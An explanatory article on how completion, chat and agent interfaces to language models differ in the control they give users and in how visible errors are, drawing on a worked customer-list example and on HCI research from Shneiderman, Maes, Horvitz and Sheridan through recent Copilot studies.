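# How completion, chat and agent interfaces to language models change user control and the visibility of errors

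## Completion, chat and agents

A large language model is a computer program that predicts which pieces of text are likely to follow a given passage. People have used these models in three main ways. In completion, the user begins a text and the model continues it; the user then keeps, edits or discards the continuation. In chat, the user writes messages, and a model with extra training as an assistant replies in turns. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a database connection, and takes several actions towards a goal between user messages.

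Completion, chat and agent interfaces are built on the same basic operation, and all are in use today, sometimes inside one program. They differ in what the user supplies, what she gets back, and whether she or the software acts on it. These differences affect how much she can steer the result and whether she will notice a mistake in time to do anything about it.

### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are short chunks of text. A common word is often a single token, while a rare word is often split into several. Given the tokens x₁ to xₜ₋₁, the model computes a probability for every token that could follow, written p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back into the model. Generating a page takes a few hundred repetitions of this process. In training, developers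 run the model over a very large body of existing text and adjust its parameters (the numbers inside it) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. A model with only this training is called a base model.

The training objective contains no term for being correct or useful. A base model produces an answer only when an answer is a likely continuation of the text so far. Still, training a model only to predict text can teach it to do other tasks. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) introduced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. It could translate, summarise and answer questions to some degree, though much less well than specialised systems. OpenAI attributed this to the many demonstrations of those tasks in ordinary web text.

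### Continuing a document

A GPT-2 user wrote the opening of a text, and the model continued it. OpenAI reported that getting a good sample took a few tries. About half the samples were reasonable on topics common in the training text, such as Brexit, but the model could do badly on technical or obscure ones. Discarding continuations was therefore part of working this way from the start. OpenAI expected such models to lead to writing assistants, better dialogue agents, translation and speech recognition, and listed fake news and spam among the likely abuses.

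On 11 June 2020, OpenAI gave outside developers access to GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, through an API, which lets other programs call the model. The developer sends a prompt and receives a completion intended to match the prompt's pattern, an exchange OpenAI (2020) described as "text in, text out". Most AI systems at the time did one job, but OpenAI offered this one for virtually any task in English. OpenAI also said openly that it wanted the revenue.

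A developer "programmed" the model by showing it a few examples of the task. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Wired that after a few questions and answers the model is suddenly "in Q&A mode", a remark that TechHQ's *OpenAI launches the ‘API’* repeats. If a prompt contained three questions with answers and then a fourth question, the most likely continuation was a fourth answer, followed by a fifth question, so the developer's own program had to cut the text off after the fourth answer. A base model could therefore already imitate one side of a conversation, as long as someone first wrote a document containing one.

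GitHub Copilot moved completion from the prompt box to the code editor. GitHub (2021) opened a technical preview on 29 June 2021. Copilot used the code already on the programmer's screen as context and suggested whole lines or functions as she typed, so she no longer had to write a prompt. Copilot ran on Codex, an OpenAI model whose training data held a much larger share of public source code than GPT-3's. GitHub said the tool would help people finish work faster, write tests and find other ways to solve a problem without tailoring a web search for each one.

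### Answering inside a chat template

Base models are awkward to instruct. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might continue with similar requests about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. It predicts what would follow the request on a random web page, and a page with one such request may well list others. The newer InstructGPT produced a short explanation of people going to the Moon and sending back pictures.

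The change came from instruction tuning, which is further training that makes a base model follow requests. (The term here includes training on human preferences.) Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out three steps, carried out with a team of 40 contractors:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to reproduce answers of that kind. This data set had about 13,000 prompts.
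2. The contractors ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict their preferences.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the first model so that its outputs scored higher with the reward model. This step used about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels.

Although the tuned model kept GPT-3's architecture, the contractors preferred its outputs to those of the untuned model 85 ± 3% of the time when both had 175 billion parameters. When the researchers added worked examples to GPT-3's prompt, the figure fell to 71 ± 4%, so careful prompting closed less than half of the gap.

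One could object that the people judging had also produced the training data, and that most of the test prompts came from customers who were already using early InstructGPT models. Ouyang and colleagues checked the first point with labellers who had written no training data and found about the same preference. On the second, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that the advantage also held on prompts that customers had sent to plain GPT-3. OpenAI made the tuned models the default on its API with that announcement, on 27 January 2022. It suggested that the process "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since the tuning used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training. (Tuning can also alter how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.)

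The paper gives an example of how people adapt to what a model can do. Customers rarely sent instructions to GPT-3, so OpenAI had to ask its contractors to write the first ones. Once an early tuned model was available, thousands of requests came in. Of the prompts in the ranking data set, 45.6% asked for a piece of writing and 8.4% were chat.

Chat adds a chat template, fixed markup that marks which text is the user's and which is the model's. When a user sends a message, the chat program puts it into a document after a marker that opens the user's turn. Any earlier messages come before it, usually preceded by the developer's instructions. The program then adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues the document token by token until it produces a marker that closes the turn. The program then stops the generation and shows the user the new text without the markup.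 When the user replies, the program adds the new message to the document and repeats the process. Mechanically, a chat is therefore a completion of a script with two roles, in which the model has been trained to write the assistant's turns and stop after each one.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. To train it, OpenAI (2022) had people write whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and mixed these with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted to dialogue. OpenAI said the format was meant to let the model answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes, challenge false premises and refuse inappropriate requests. The announcement compared two replies to a question about Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT accepted the premise and said he was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506 before playing along.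 Among other faults, OpenAI noted that the model usually guessed what the user meant by an ambiguous request, when ideally it would have asked.

### Acting in a loop

A chat model on its own changes nothing outside the conversation. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the only thing a language model can do out of the box is "emit text", and another process must follow any instructions in that text. An agent combines a language model with a program that follows such instructions. The program writes the goal and a list of available tools into the document. The model continues the document with a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a tool and its inputs. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the document, and the model continues from there. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer or the program reaches a limit on the number of steps.

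Almost a year before ChatGPT, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) described an early agent in *WebGPT*. They trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. At each step the model received a written summary that included the question and the text at its current position on the page. It had to respond with one of a dozen or so commands, such as running a search, following a link, scrolling, or quoting a passage. Each step began with a fresh context, so the summary was the model's only record of earlier steps. Browsing stopped when the model ended it, reached a maximum number of actions (100 in the evaluations), or had collected as much quoted text as the rules allowed. The model then wrote an answer from the quotations. The researchers required these references so that human judges could check facts without researching each question from scratch. In their comparisons, people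 preferred the best model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

GPT-3 could not use the browser without further training because it had never seen the command format, so the WebGPT team collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser. Ten months later, in *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) got a loop running without further training. They put between one and six worked examples in the prompt of PaLM-540B, a large Google model. In question answering, each example repeated a sequence of thought (a sentence or two of reasoning), action and observation (what the action returned).

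ReAct's notation for an agent closely resembles that of next-token prediction. At step t, the context is everything the agent has seen and done so far, cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), where each o is an observation and each a is an action. The agent chooses its next action according to a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), which has the same form as the formula for the next token, with whole actions in place of tokens. ReAct expands the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. A thought is an action from L. It doesn't change the outside world, but it is added to the context, where later steps can use it.

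Yao and colleagues hoped that reasoning would help the model plan and adjust, while actions fetched facts it lacked. On Fever, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, combining reasoning and actions scored 60.9%, against 58.9% for actions alone and 56.3% for reasoning alone. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one Wikipedia passage, reasoning alone scored slightly higher than the combination, 29.4% to 27.4%. In a hand-labelled sample of the combined method's wrong answers, they attributed 47% to faulty reasoning. A frequent form of this, specific to the loop, was the model repeating its earlier thoughts and actions without moving on.

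Why ReAct prompting works is in dispute. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) tests it on household text games and similar tasks, and traces the gains to a close resemblance between the worked examples and the task. Changes as trivial as swapping in synonyms upset the results. This is a serious objection to the idea that interleaved thoughts make a model plan better. It does not undermine the loop as a way of building software, and *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), on models for industrial 3D printing, still describes the same cycle of thought, tool call and observation.

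Products followed in 2023. On 23 March, OpenAI began adding plugins to ChatGPT. The system placed a description of each enabled plugin in the conversation, and the model could then call the service behind it. OpenAI wanted plugins to provide current information, run computations and act on a user's behalf, such as by booking a flight or ordering food, but it warned in the announcement that mistaken actions could do harm. In June, OpenAI released function calling, which gave any developer the same mechanism. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* explains that the developer describes some functions and the model can output a structured data object with the arguments for one of them. The developer's code then runs the function and passes back the result. In *OpenAI*, a blog note from the day of the release, the programmer Simon Willison recognised this as effectively the ReAct pattern.

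Later steps mostly widened the set of tools. In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of computer use, in which its model Claude works from screenshots and issues mouse movements and keystrokes. The aim was for Claude to operate software made for people without a special connection to each program. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex spread in 2025 and 2026. Their tools let them read and edit a software project's files and run commands and tests, and their makers offered them as a way to delegate whole programming tasks.

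### Paradigm, model, product and configuration

Completion, chat and agent are interaction paradigms, general ways of using a language model defined by what the user provides, what comes back and who acts on it. *A Taxonomy for Human-LLM Interaction Modes* (Gao, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024), a review of 73 papers, uses different categories. It calls any pattern of interaction between user and computer an interaction mode, and counts text completion as a one-turn conversation. Separating completion from chat is useful for studying control, because a completion appears in the user's document, among her sentences or lines of code, while a chat reply arrives as a separate message that she has to transfer herself.

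The same model can be used under different paradigms. The ReAct experiments show this most clearly, since one frozen model answered directly, wrote out its reasoning or used tools depending only on the prompt. Outside the laboratory, the paradigm and the model have usually changed together. OpenAI trained GPT-3 further to make WebGPT, trained it in another way to make InstructGPT, and built ChatGPT on a model from the later GPT-3.5 series. Anyone who compares GPT-3 in a completion box with ChatGPT in a chat window is therefore changing both the interface and the model, and cannot tell from the result alone which made the difference.

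The product is also a poor guide to the paradigm, because one product can offer several. ChatGPT started as chat and gained tools four months later. GitHub Copilot started as completion and later added a chat panel and an agent mode, so a programmer can accept suggested grey text with a keystroke, ask about an error in a panel, and have an agent edit several files, all in one editor window. The appearance of the interface is not a reliable guide either. A chat assistant that runs five searches before it replies is an agent by the definition above, even though its user sees an ordinary conversation. The case of a single search is less clear, but the classification matters little there.

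The deployment configuration is the set of product settings that determine what the model may do, what it must ask about and what can be undone. OpenAI limited its 2023 browsing plugin to fetching pages, so it could not submit forms, and ran the code plugin in a sealed environment without internet access. The same model in the same loop could have placed orders if OpenAI had set looser limits. The configuration also determines whether an agent must get permission before each step.

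*Interaction with LLM-Based Systems* (2026), a review of 87 studies, makes a similar distinction. It classifies systems separately by interaction mechanism and by level of autonomy, which ranges from only giving advice to carrying out long sequences of actions with little intervention. A system with an elaborate interaction mechanism can still have low autonomy if the user has to confirm its actions. The review used one database and favoured papers that were highly cited, recent or close to its search terms, so it describes the research but not how common each arrangement is in practice.

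### One task, three ways

A shop owner wants to remove the duplicates from a list of a few thousand customers. Anna Kovacs, for example, appears once under her full name and once as "A. Kovacs", with the same e-mail address. The list also contains a married couple who share an e-mail address but place separate orders.

With completion, she works in a code editor on her own script, which already loads the list from a file. She types a comment describing what the next part should do, and the model suggests a line of code that keeps only the first entry for each e-mail address. She can accept the line, edit it or type something else. The list doesn't change until she runs the script.

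With chat, she describes the list and asks for a script that removes duplicates. The model replies with a complete program and a short explanation of how it works. She can copy the program into a file and run it, or first tell the model that some families share an address and get a second version.

With an agent, she writes one sentence asking it to remove the duplicate customers. The agent is connected to the shop's database. It looks up the customer table's columns, counts the e-mail addresses that occur more than once, deletes the extra rows, checks how many are left and reports that the list is clean.

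Completion, chat and an agent may all use the same rule, one entry per e-mail address, which deletes one spouse's entry because the married couple share an address. With completion, the rule is a line in the owner's own script, with chat it is somewhere in a program that she may or may not read, and with an agent it may already have been applied to the database by the time she hears back.

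## What user control over a language model consists of

The shop owner's ability to prevent or repair the loss of a customer's record depends on how much control she has over the work.

A user controls a result to the extent that she could have made it different had she wanted something else. She can do this by specifying what she wants before the work begins, steering the work while it is going on, stopping it, or undoing what has already happened. She can have some of these powers without the others. For example, someone sending an e-mail specifies every word but usually can't take the message back, while someone shuffling songs on a music player specifies very little but can skip any song.

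Steering and stopping also depend on timing. A point of involvement is a moment when the user sees something and can change what happens next. The interval between two such points limits how much can go wrong before the user can respond. Elapsed time is a poor measure of this interval, because an agent may read files harmlessly for an hour and then delete a database table in a second. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of trading programs that could destabilise a market before any trader can react, which makes the trader's authority over them meaningless.

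The usual arrangement for each paradigm is as follows.

| | Completion | Chat | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specify | Begin the text; what is already on the page counts too | Describe the request in a message | State a goal and choose which tools the agent may use |
| Steer | Edit the text or type something else | Send a correction after a reply | Step in when the agent asks, or when the product accepts a message mid-task |
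| Stop | Ignore the suggestion | Halt the reply or leave it unused | Interrupt the run; completed actions stand |
| Undo | Delete the words | Discard the reply, if she has not yet used it | Depends on the action and on whether a backup exists |
| Interval between points of involvement | A few words or lines | One reply | One action or a whole task |

The agent column varies most from product to product, because the deployment configuration sets when the agent must ask and whether it works on live data. The easy undo in the chat column lasts only until the owner copies the program and runs it on her only copy of the list. After that, she needs a backup to undo the changes, as the agent's user does.

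Some researchers use "control" more broadly. *User-Centric Design Paradigms for Trust and Control in Human-LLM-Interactions* (Belosevic, 2025) surveys ways for users to control properties of a model, such as its privacy or accuracy. The four powers concern only a person's control over one piece of work.

### The gulfs of execution and evaluation

A user may have a power and still find it hard to use. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) describes two gaps between a person and a computer system. The gulf of execution is the gap between the person's goals and the commands the system accepts. The gulf of evaluation is the gap between what the system displays and the person's judgement of whether she has reached her goals.

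In one of their examples, an operator wants to control how fast the water in a tank rises, but the meter shows only the current level, so he has to work out the rate in his head from successive readings. A display of the rate would spare him that work.

Language models have greatly narrowed the gulf of execution for many tasks. The shop owner can ask an agent to remove duplicates without knowing any database language. But the models haven't narrowed the gulf of evaluation in the same way. When the agent reports that the list is clean, she can't tell from its message that one spouse is missing, whereas the operator of the water tank had the readings.

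Hutchins and colleagues also distinguished two metaphors for an interface. In a conversation, the user and the system exchange descriptions of a world that the user doesn't act on directly. In a model world, she acts on the objects themselves, or on representations that behave like them. They pointed out that a person in a conversation can refer to what someone said earlier but cannot operate on it. Chat follows the conversation metaphor. Completion is closer to a model world, since the language model's words become part of the user's document, where she can change them and have the language model continue from the changed version.

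This supports completion only in part, because according to the same paper, descriptions work better for repetitive operations and for whole classes of objects. For example, writing "every customer who shares an e-mail address with another" is easier than pointing to a few thousand customers one at a time.

The paper also helps to separate control from the feeling of control. Hutchins and colleagues treated directness as an impression, and found that practice alone could produce it. An expert user of vi, a text editor with terse commands, told them that he only had to think of deleting a word and his fingers typed "dw". He felt that nothing could be more direct, though the command was still arbitrary. A chat assistant can produce a similar feeling by replying that it will leave shared addresses alone, but whether the user has control depends on what the next version of the program does.

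The other is ease of use. Middle C is easier to play on a piano than on a violin because one key produces it, but a violinist can control vibrato and slight changes of pitch, which a pianist cannot. Writing one sentence to an agent is likewise the easiest of the shop owner's three methods, partly because she lets the model decide what counts as a duplicate.

### Direct manipulation and delegation

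In the 1980s the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman gave the name "direct manipulation" to interfaces that keep the object of interest in view and let the user change it through quick, small, reversible actions with visible effects. Such an interface lets the user steer and undo, two of the four powers, at very short intervals. In 1997 Shneiderman debated the future of direct manipulation with Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory, who built software agents. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debate.

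Shneiderman showed FilmFinder, a program that displayed films as points on a chart. The user filtered them by length with a slider and by category with a button, and the display updated within a tenth of a second. He argued that people who understand a display and can predict what it will do are willing to take responsibility for their decisions. Talk of intelligent, autonomous agents worried him because it presented the computer as the responsible party.

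Maes replied that this style of interaction came from a time when a computer held only what its user had put there. She argued that people would now have to delegate, because the web was vast and constantly changing, most of its users had no training, and people had more to keep track of than they could manage. Her group's Kasbah system bought and sold second-hand goods for its users. A seller could tell her agent to ask $12 for a CD, go no lower than $9, finish within two months and hold out on price until near the end. Maes answered the charge that agents take control away by saying that users give up some of it, as a driver does with a car mechanic. The driver tells the mechanic what to repair and doesn't mind how it is done, provided that the result is satisfactory and she saves time.

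Kasbah shows what the exchange involves. The seller specifies her terms in detail and gives up steering the individual negotiations.

Maes and Shneiderman agreed on more than the title of their debate suggests. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and wanted users to be able to bypass them. Shneiderman accepted adaptive software under the surface as long as the controls remained predictable, much as an engine adjusts itself while the driver presses the accelerator. Maes thought that they disagreed partly because he studied professionals with well-organised data and she studied casual users of the web. She said that she had chosen applications in which errors do little harm, such as suggesting a web page, because it would be very hard to build agents that are always right. Her defence of delegation therefore doesn't automatically extend to an agent that can delete customer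 records.

Shneiderman and Maes both sometimes spoke of the user's sense of control when the issue was her actual control. A story that Shneiderman added to the published excerpts shows the difference. Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. Alan Wexelblat was using that camera to photograph the event while they spoke. He pointed it at the stage, unaware that it focused on a narrow area in the centre of the frame, which fell on a poster in the background. Almost all the pictures were unusable, and Shneiderman found out only when he went through the slides.

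Two years later, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research tried to combine the two approaches. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* sets out his twelve principles for systems in which either the user or the software may take the next step. Several protect the four powers. The user should be able to start and end an automated service directly and refine its results. Software that is unsure of the user's goal should do less, but do it correctly, so that the user has less to undo.

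His test system, LookOut, read an e-mail that the user had opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. It then waited, asked her or opened the calendar, depending on that estimate and on the benefits and drawbacks of acting. If it could not work out the day, it displayed the most likely week.

Horvitz derived the rule for acting from expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Let p be the probability that the user has a certain goal. Let B be the benefit of acting rather than waiting if she does have it, and C the cost of acting rather than waiting if she does not. Acting is better when pB > (1 − p)C, that is, when p exceeds the threshold

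p* = C / (B + C).

As an illustration, suppose that B is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the user can close an unwanted calendar with a click, C might be 0.05, and the system should act once p passes 0.2. If the action permanently deletes records and C is 0.8, the threshold rises to 0.8. Making an action reversible lowers C, so software can take more initiative when its actions are easy to undo. Asking first slightly inconveniences the user whether or not she has the goal, so it tends to be best at intermediate probabilities.

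The formula describes when automatic action serves the user, but an action can serve her without being under her control. For example, a system could estimate her wishes perfectly and give her no way to overrule it.

### Levels of automation and autonomy

Engineers had been grading the division of work between people and computers since the 1970s. The ten-level scale in Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, became the standard reference. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers all the options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 only one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, at level 8 it informs them only if they ask, and at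 level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it acts without any human involvement.

An agent that requests permission for each deletion is at level 5. With auto-approve on and a report after each deletion, the same agent is at level 7, even though the model hasn't changed. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the user is told afterwards. The scale therefore combines her power to intervene with her knowledge of events, so the level alone may not show which of them she has lost.

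Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. When the shop owner uses completion, the model proposes the action, a line of code, while she supplies the data and runs the script. The agent handles all four stages. Parasuraman and colleagues stressed that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. When the owner stops writing the script, for example, her new job is to check what the agent did.

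These scales are more useful as vocabulary than for making predictions. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. In a reply to Kaber, another automation researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its scale on the user's role. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and illustrates five levels with the same agent, the same tools and the same request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI.

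| Level | User's role | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plan and direct the work; the agent acts only when she invokes it or approves its suggestion |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edit the plan and the agent's output, divide up the tasks, take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Comment, request changes, pause the agent or have it repeat steps; she may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Choose in advance which actions need approval, then approve or refuse them and resolve blockages |
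| 5 | Observer | Read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch |

The user specifies the request at every level. She can steer the agent less at each higher level and not at all at level 5, though she can still stop it. An agent's level has little bearing on whether its changes to the outside world can be undone, since an agent at any level might work on a live database or on a copy.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability (how well the agent performs) and from agency (its capacity to form and carry out intentions, which depends partly on its tools). An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it runs all day without supervision. Their proposed test partly conflates autonomy with capability. Evaluators run the agent alone, then add user involvement until it reaches a target score. An agent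 that performs poorly but never consults anyone would need a lot of help to reach that score, so it could be rated low in autonomy.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels and requires stricter governance at the higher ones. Labels in such scales can describe either the AI's role or the user's. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares the five-level scale with an earlier one by Morris and colleagues, in which a "consultant" is an AI that contributes only when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the user, and the agent leads the work.

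Giving an agent little autonomy does not guarantee the user control. An agent that asks her fifty questions she can't understand involves her constantly but gives her little influence. Another agent might work all night on a copy of the database without messaging her, then present a readable list of changes in the morning. She could reject any of them before they affected real customers.

### Whether more automation means less control

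Many people assume that a user must lose control as a system becomes more automated. The reasoning behind this can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. To automate a step is to have the computer decide it or carry it out in the user's place.
2. The user controls a step only if she decides it or carries it out herself.
3. Her control over a task is the sum of her control over its steps.
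4. Each automated step therefore leaves her with less control over the task.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejects the conclusion that more automation means less human control. He traces it to one-dimensional scales such as Sheridan and Verplank's, and admits that his own textbook repeated it. He instead treats automation and human control as separate axes, and argues that designers should often aim for a high level of both. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) notes that a design can then fail in two ways, by having too much automation and too little human control, or too much human control and too little automation.

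His examples cast doubt on the second premise. Lift passengers choose the floor without operating the motor or the doors. A lit button confirms the choice, and a display shows the lift's progress. A phone camera sets its own focus and aperture but shows the picture in advance, so a user who sees it focusing on a bush can tap the person behind the bush on the screen. In both cases the user controls a step that the machine performs, because she can set its target and see how it is doing.

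The third premise is also doubtful, because some steps matter much more to the user than others. Shneiderman compares several designs for a pump that delivers pain medication. A fully automatic pump can choose doses from sensor readings, but the sensors can't measure how much pain the patient feels. A simple manual pump delivers a dose when the patient squeezes a trigger, then locks for typically 6 to 10 minutes to prevent an overdose. Shneiderman prefers a design that keeps the trigger and uses sensors and machine learning to select a suitable dose. The patient gives up some control over the size of each dose but still decides when she needs relief, which only she can judge well.

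Lifts and thermostats show that automation doesn't always reduce control, but they don't show that a typical language-model agent offers both. A lift has a short list of destinations and a thermostat has one number to set, while a request to clean up a customer list can be interpreted in many ways. Shneiderman places creative and poorly understood tasks at the research frontier, and says that the field still needs objective measures of control and autonomy.

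His reply doesn't refute a more modest version of the argument. Delegation saves time largely because the user doesn't examine every step. If she reviewed them all, she would regain the power to steer but lose much of the saving, and monitoring automation is demanding work, as Bainbridge pointed out in 1983. The user therefore has to give up some control over detail, as Maes conceded. She can keep control over the features she cares about if she can specify them, check them in the result and reverse a bad outcome. The shop owner, for example, cares about keeping both spouses on her list but has no reason to care how the agent sorts the table.

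### Three difficult cases

The power to stop an agent is useful only to a user who knows she has it and learns in time that she needs it. An observer at level 5 without the log can stop the agent at any moment but can't see what it is doing. She can limit the total damage by capping the length of the run, but she will prevent a particular mistake only by luck. Feng and colleagues therefore say that the off-switch needs effective monitoring tools. Such an arrangement failed badly in the Boeing 737 MAX. According to Shneiderman, the manual did not mention the aircraft's automatic MCAS system, and the pilots had no training in switching to manual override.

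A prohibition typed into a prompt is weaker than a permission that the system enforces. If the shop owner writes "do not delete anything", her sentence becomes part of the text from which the model predicts its next tokens. This makes a deletion command less likely, but the model can still produce one, and the surrounding program will then carry it out. If she instead gives the agent a database account without the right to delete, any deletion command will fail. The typed prohibition is a specification, while the restricted account works more like a stop that she has arranged in advance. It resembles the interlocks in Shneiderman's paper, such as the one that prevents a pilot from engaging reverse thrust until a landing-gear sensor registers that the plane is on the ground.

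Enforcement also has a weakness, because it applies a technical rule regardless of the rule's purpose. An account that cannot delete rows may still be able to overwrite them with blanks, and the restriction also blocks deletions the owner wants. "Keep both members of a married couple" is easy to write in a prompt but very hard to express as a database permission. The owner may need the prompt to convey what she means and the restriction to limit the damage if the model gets it wrong.

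Finally, suppose that the owner can't program. She couldn't have written a script to remove the duplicates, but she can now ask an agent to do it in one sentence. She gains the power to specify a result and get it, and she doesn't give up any steering, as an expert does when switching from writing scripts to using an agent.

How much control the shop owner has gained depends on the gulf of evaluation, which is how hard it is to tell whether the change worked. Maes doesn't need to understand engines to notice that her car still won't start. The shop owner can look up a few families she knows and count the entries before and after, without reading any code. If a spouse is missing, she can restore the backup and ask again with a better rule. If she has no backup or doesn't know what to check, she can change her customer list more easily but has little control over the result.

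## Steering what the model writes with prompts, suggestions and conversation

In completion and chat, nothing happens to the customer list until the shop owner uses the model's text. Her control over that text depends on what she gives the model and what she does with its output. Completion can offer her finer settings and smaller pieces of text, while chat lets her ask in her own words and then ask again.

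### Controls in completion

Users of a completion interface steer the model mainly with the text already on the page. A half-finished sentence about a product will probably continue differently under the heading "Press release" than under "Complaint". The text doesn't have to contain an instruction. In code, for example, a clear function name gives the model a good deal of information about what should follow.

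Worked examples make this steering more precise. Suppose the shop owner writes out two pairs of customer names, each pair sharing an e-mail address. She labels Anna Kovacs and A. Kovacs "same person", and Maria and João Silva "different people". She then adds a third pair and lets the model write the label. The examples show the model the exception for couples without her having to state it. But two examples are consistent with many rules. The model might label any pair with different full first names "different people", which would leave Bob and Robert Jones on the list as separate customers.

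Other controls act on the probabilities. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens them before the program picks a token. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token i, then at temperature T the program picks from the adjusted probabilities

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T).

If three possible tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At temperatures close to zero, the program almost always picks the most likely token. A low temperature makes the output more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, because if the model's most likely answer is wrong, the user will keep getting it.

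Developers often use several such settings together. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, built a writing assistant on GPT-3 and set the temperature to 0.85 to vary its suggestions. They also penalized repetition, and made line breaks and lists less likely so that the suggestions would read as running prose.

A user can also ask for several candidates and choose one. If each has an independent chance q of being usable, the chance that at least one of n is usable is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 0.3, three candidates give a 66% chance and ten give 97%. The user still has to read the candidates and recognise a usable one. If the prompt is misleading, q is close to zero for every candidate, so changing the prompt would help more than asking for more candidates.

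Editing is a form of prompting too. If she corrects a column name in the first line of her script, the model works from the corrected name when it suggests the second. (Some experimental editors also highlight the words that the model was least sure of.)

### How programmers work with suggestions

GitHub Copilot gave researchers an early chance to watch people steer a model through a whole task. In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke and colleagues (2022) recorded 20 programmers, nine of whom had used Copilot before, as they worked for 20 to 40 minutes and talked through what they were doing. The researchers built a theory from the recordings and designed new tasks to test it as they went. They identified two modes of working, which the programmers switched between freely.

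In acceleration mode, the programmer already knows what to write and uses Copilot to type it faster. She wants only the rest of the line or loop, and she glances at a suggestion for the function names and control structures she has in mind. Long suggestions interrupt her. One participant rejected a 16-line suggestion after four seconds, while others felt compelled to read such blocks and lost their train of thought. Three of the programmers had switched Copilot off before the study, and all three mentioned that it was distracting.

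In exploration mode, the programmer doesn't know how to proceed and looks to Copilot for a plan, an unfamiliar command or a starting structure. She writes a comment describing her goal, opens a separate pane with many suggestions and picks pieces from them. Comments made up 57.2% of the prompts in exploration and 13.1% in acceleration, where most prompts were the code the programmer was already typing. Participants said comments gave them more control than code did. Several deleted the comments afterwards because they had written them only for Copilot.

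Participants spent a total of 248.6 minutes in exploration and 104.7 in acceleration. Suggestions are also harder to judge in exploration, because the programmer has no mental picture to compare them with. Participants made up for this by reading line by line, running the code, consulting documentation or relying on the compiler to find mistakes. Some used weaker evidence. One participant, who had never used a certain networking library, saw the same command in several suggestions and concluded that it must be right. Repetition shows that the model gives the command a high probability, but a common mistake would also be repeated. Another participant never finished his task because Copilot had opened a file in read-only mode, and he spent a long time adding code to fix a problem he didn't have.

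*Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) shows more clearly how much work the checking involves. In the study, 21 programmers each spent up to about 20 minutes on a task with the August 2022 version of Copilot. Immediately afterwards, each programmer watched a recording of the session and labelled every segment with one of 12 activities, such as writing new code, waiting for a suggestion or verifying one. The researchers called this scheme CUPS, for CodeRec User Programming States.

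Programmers who use completion spend much of their time reviewing suggestions. Verifying them took 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity, while writing new code took about 14%. Copilot-related activity, which also included writing prompts, waiting, editing suggestions and putting off checks, took 51.5% in total. Individuals varied a lot, and there was no comparison group without Copilot, so it's unclear whether the tool saved time overall, though 17 of the 21 participants thought it had.

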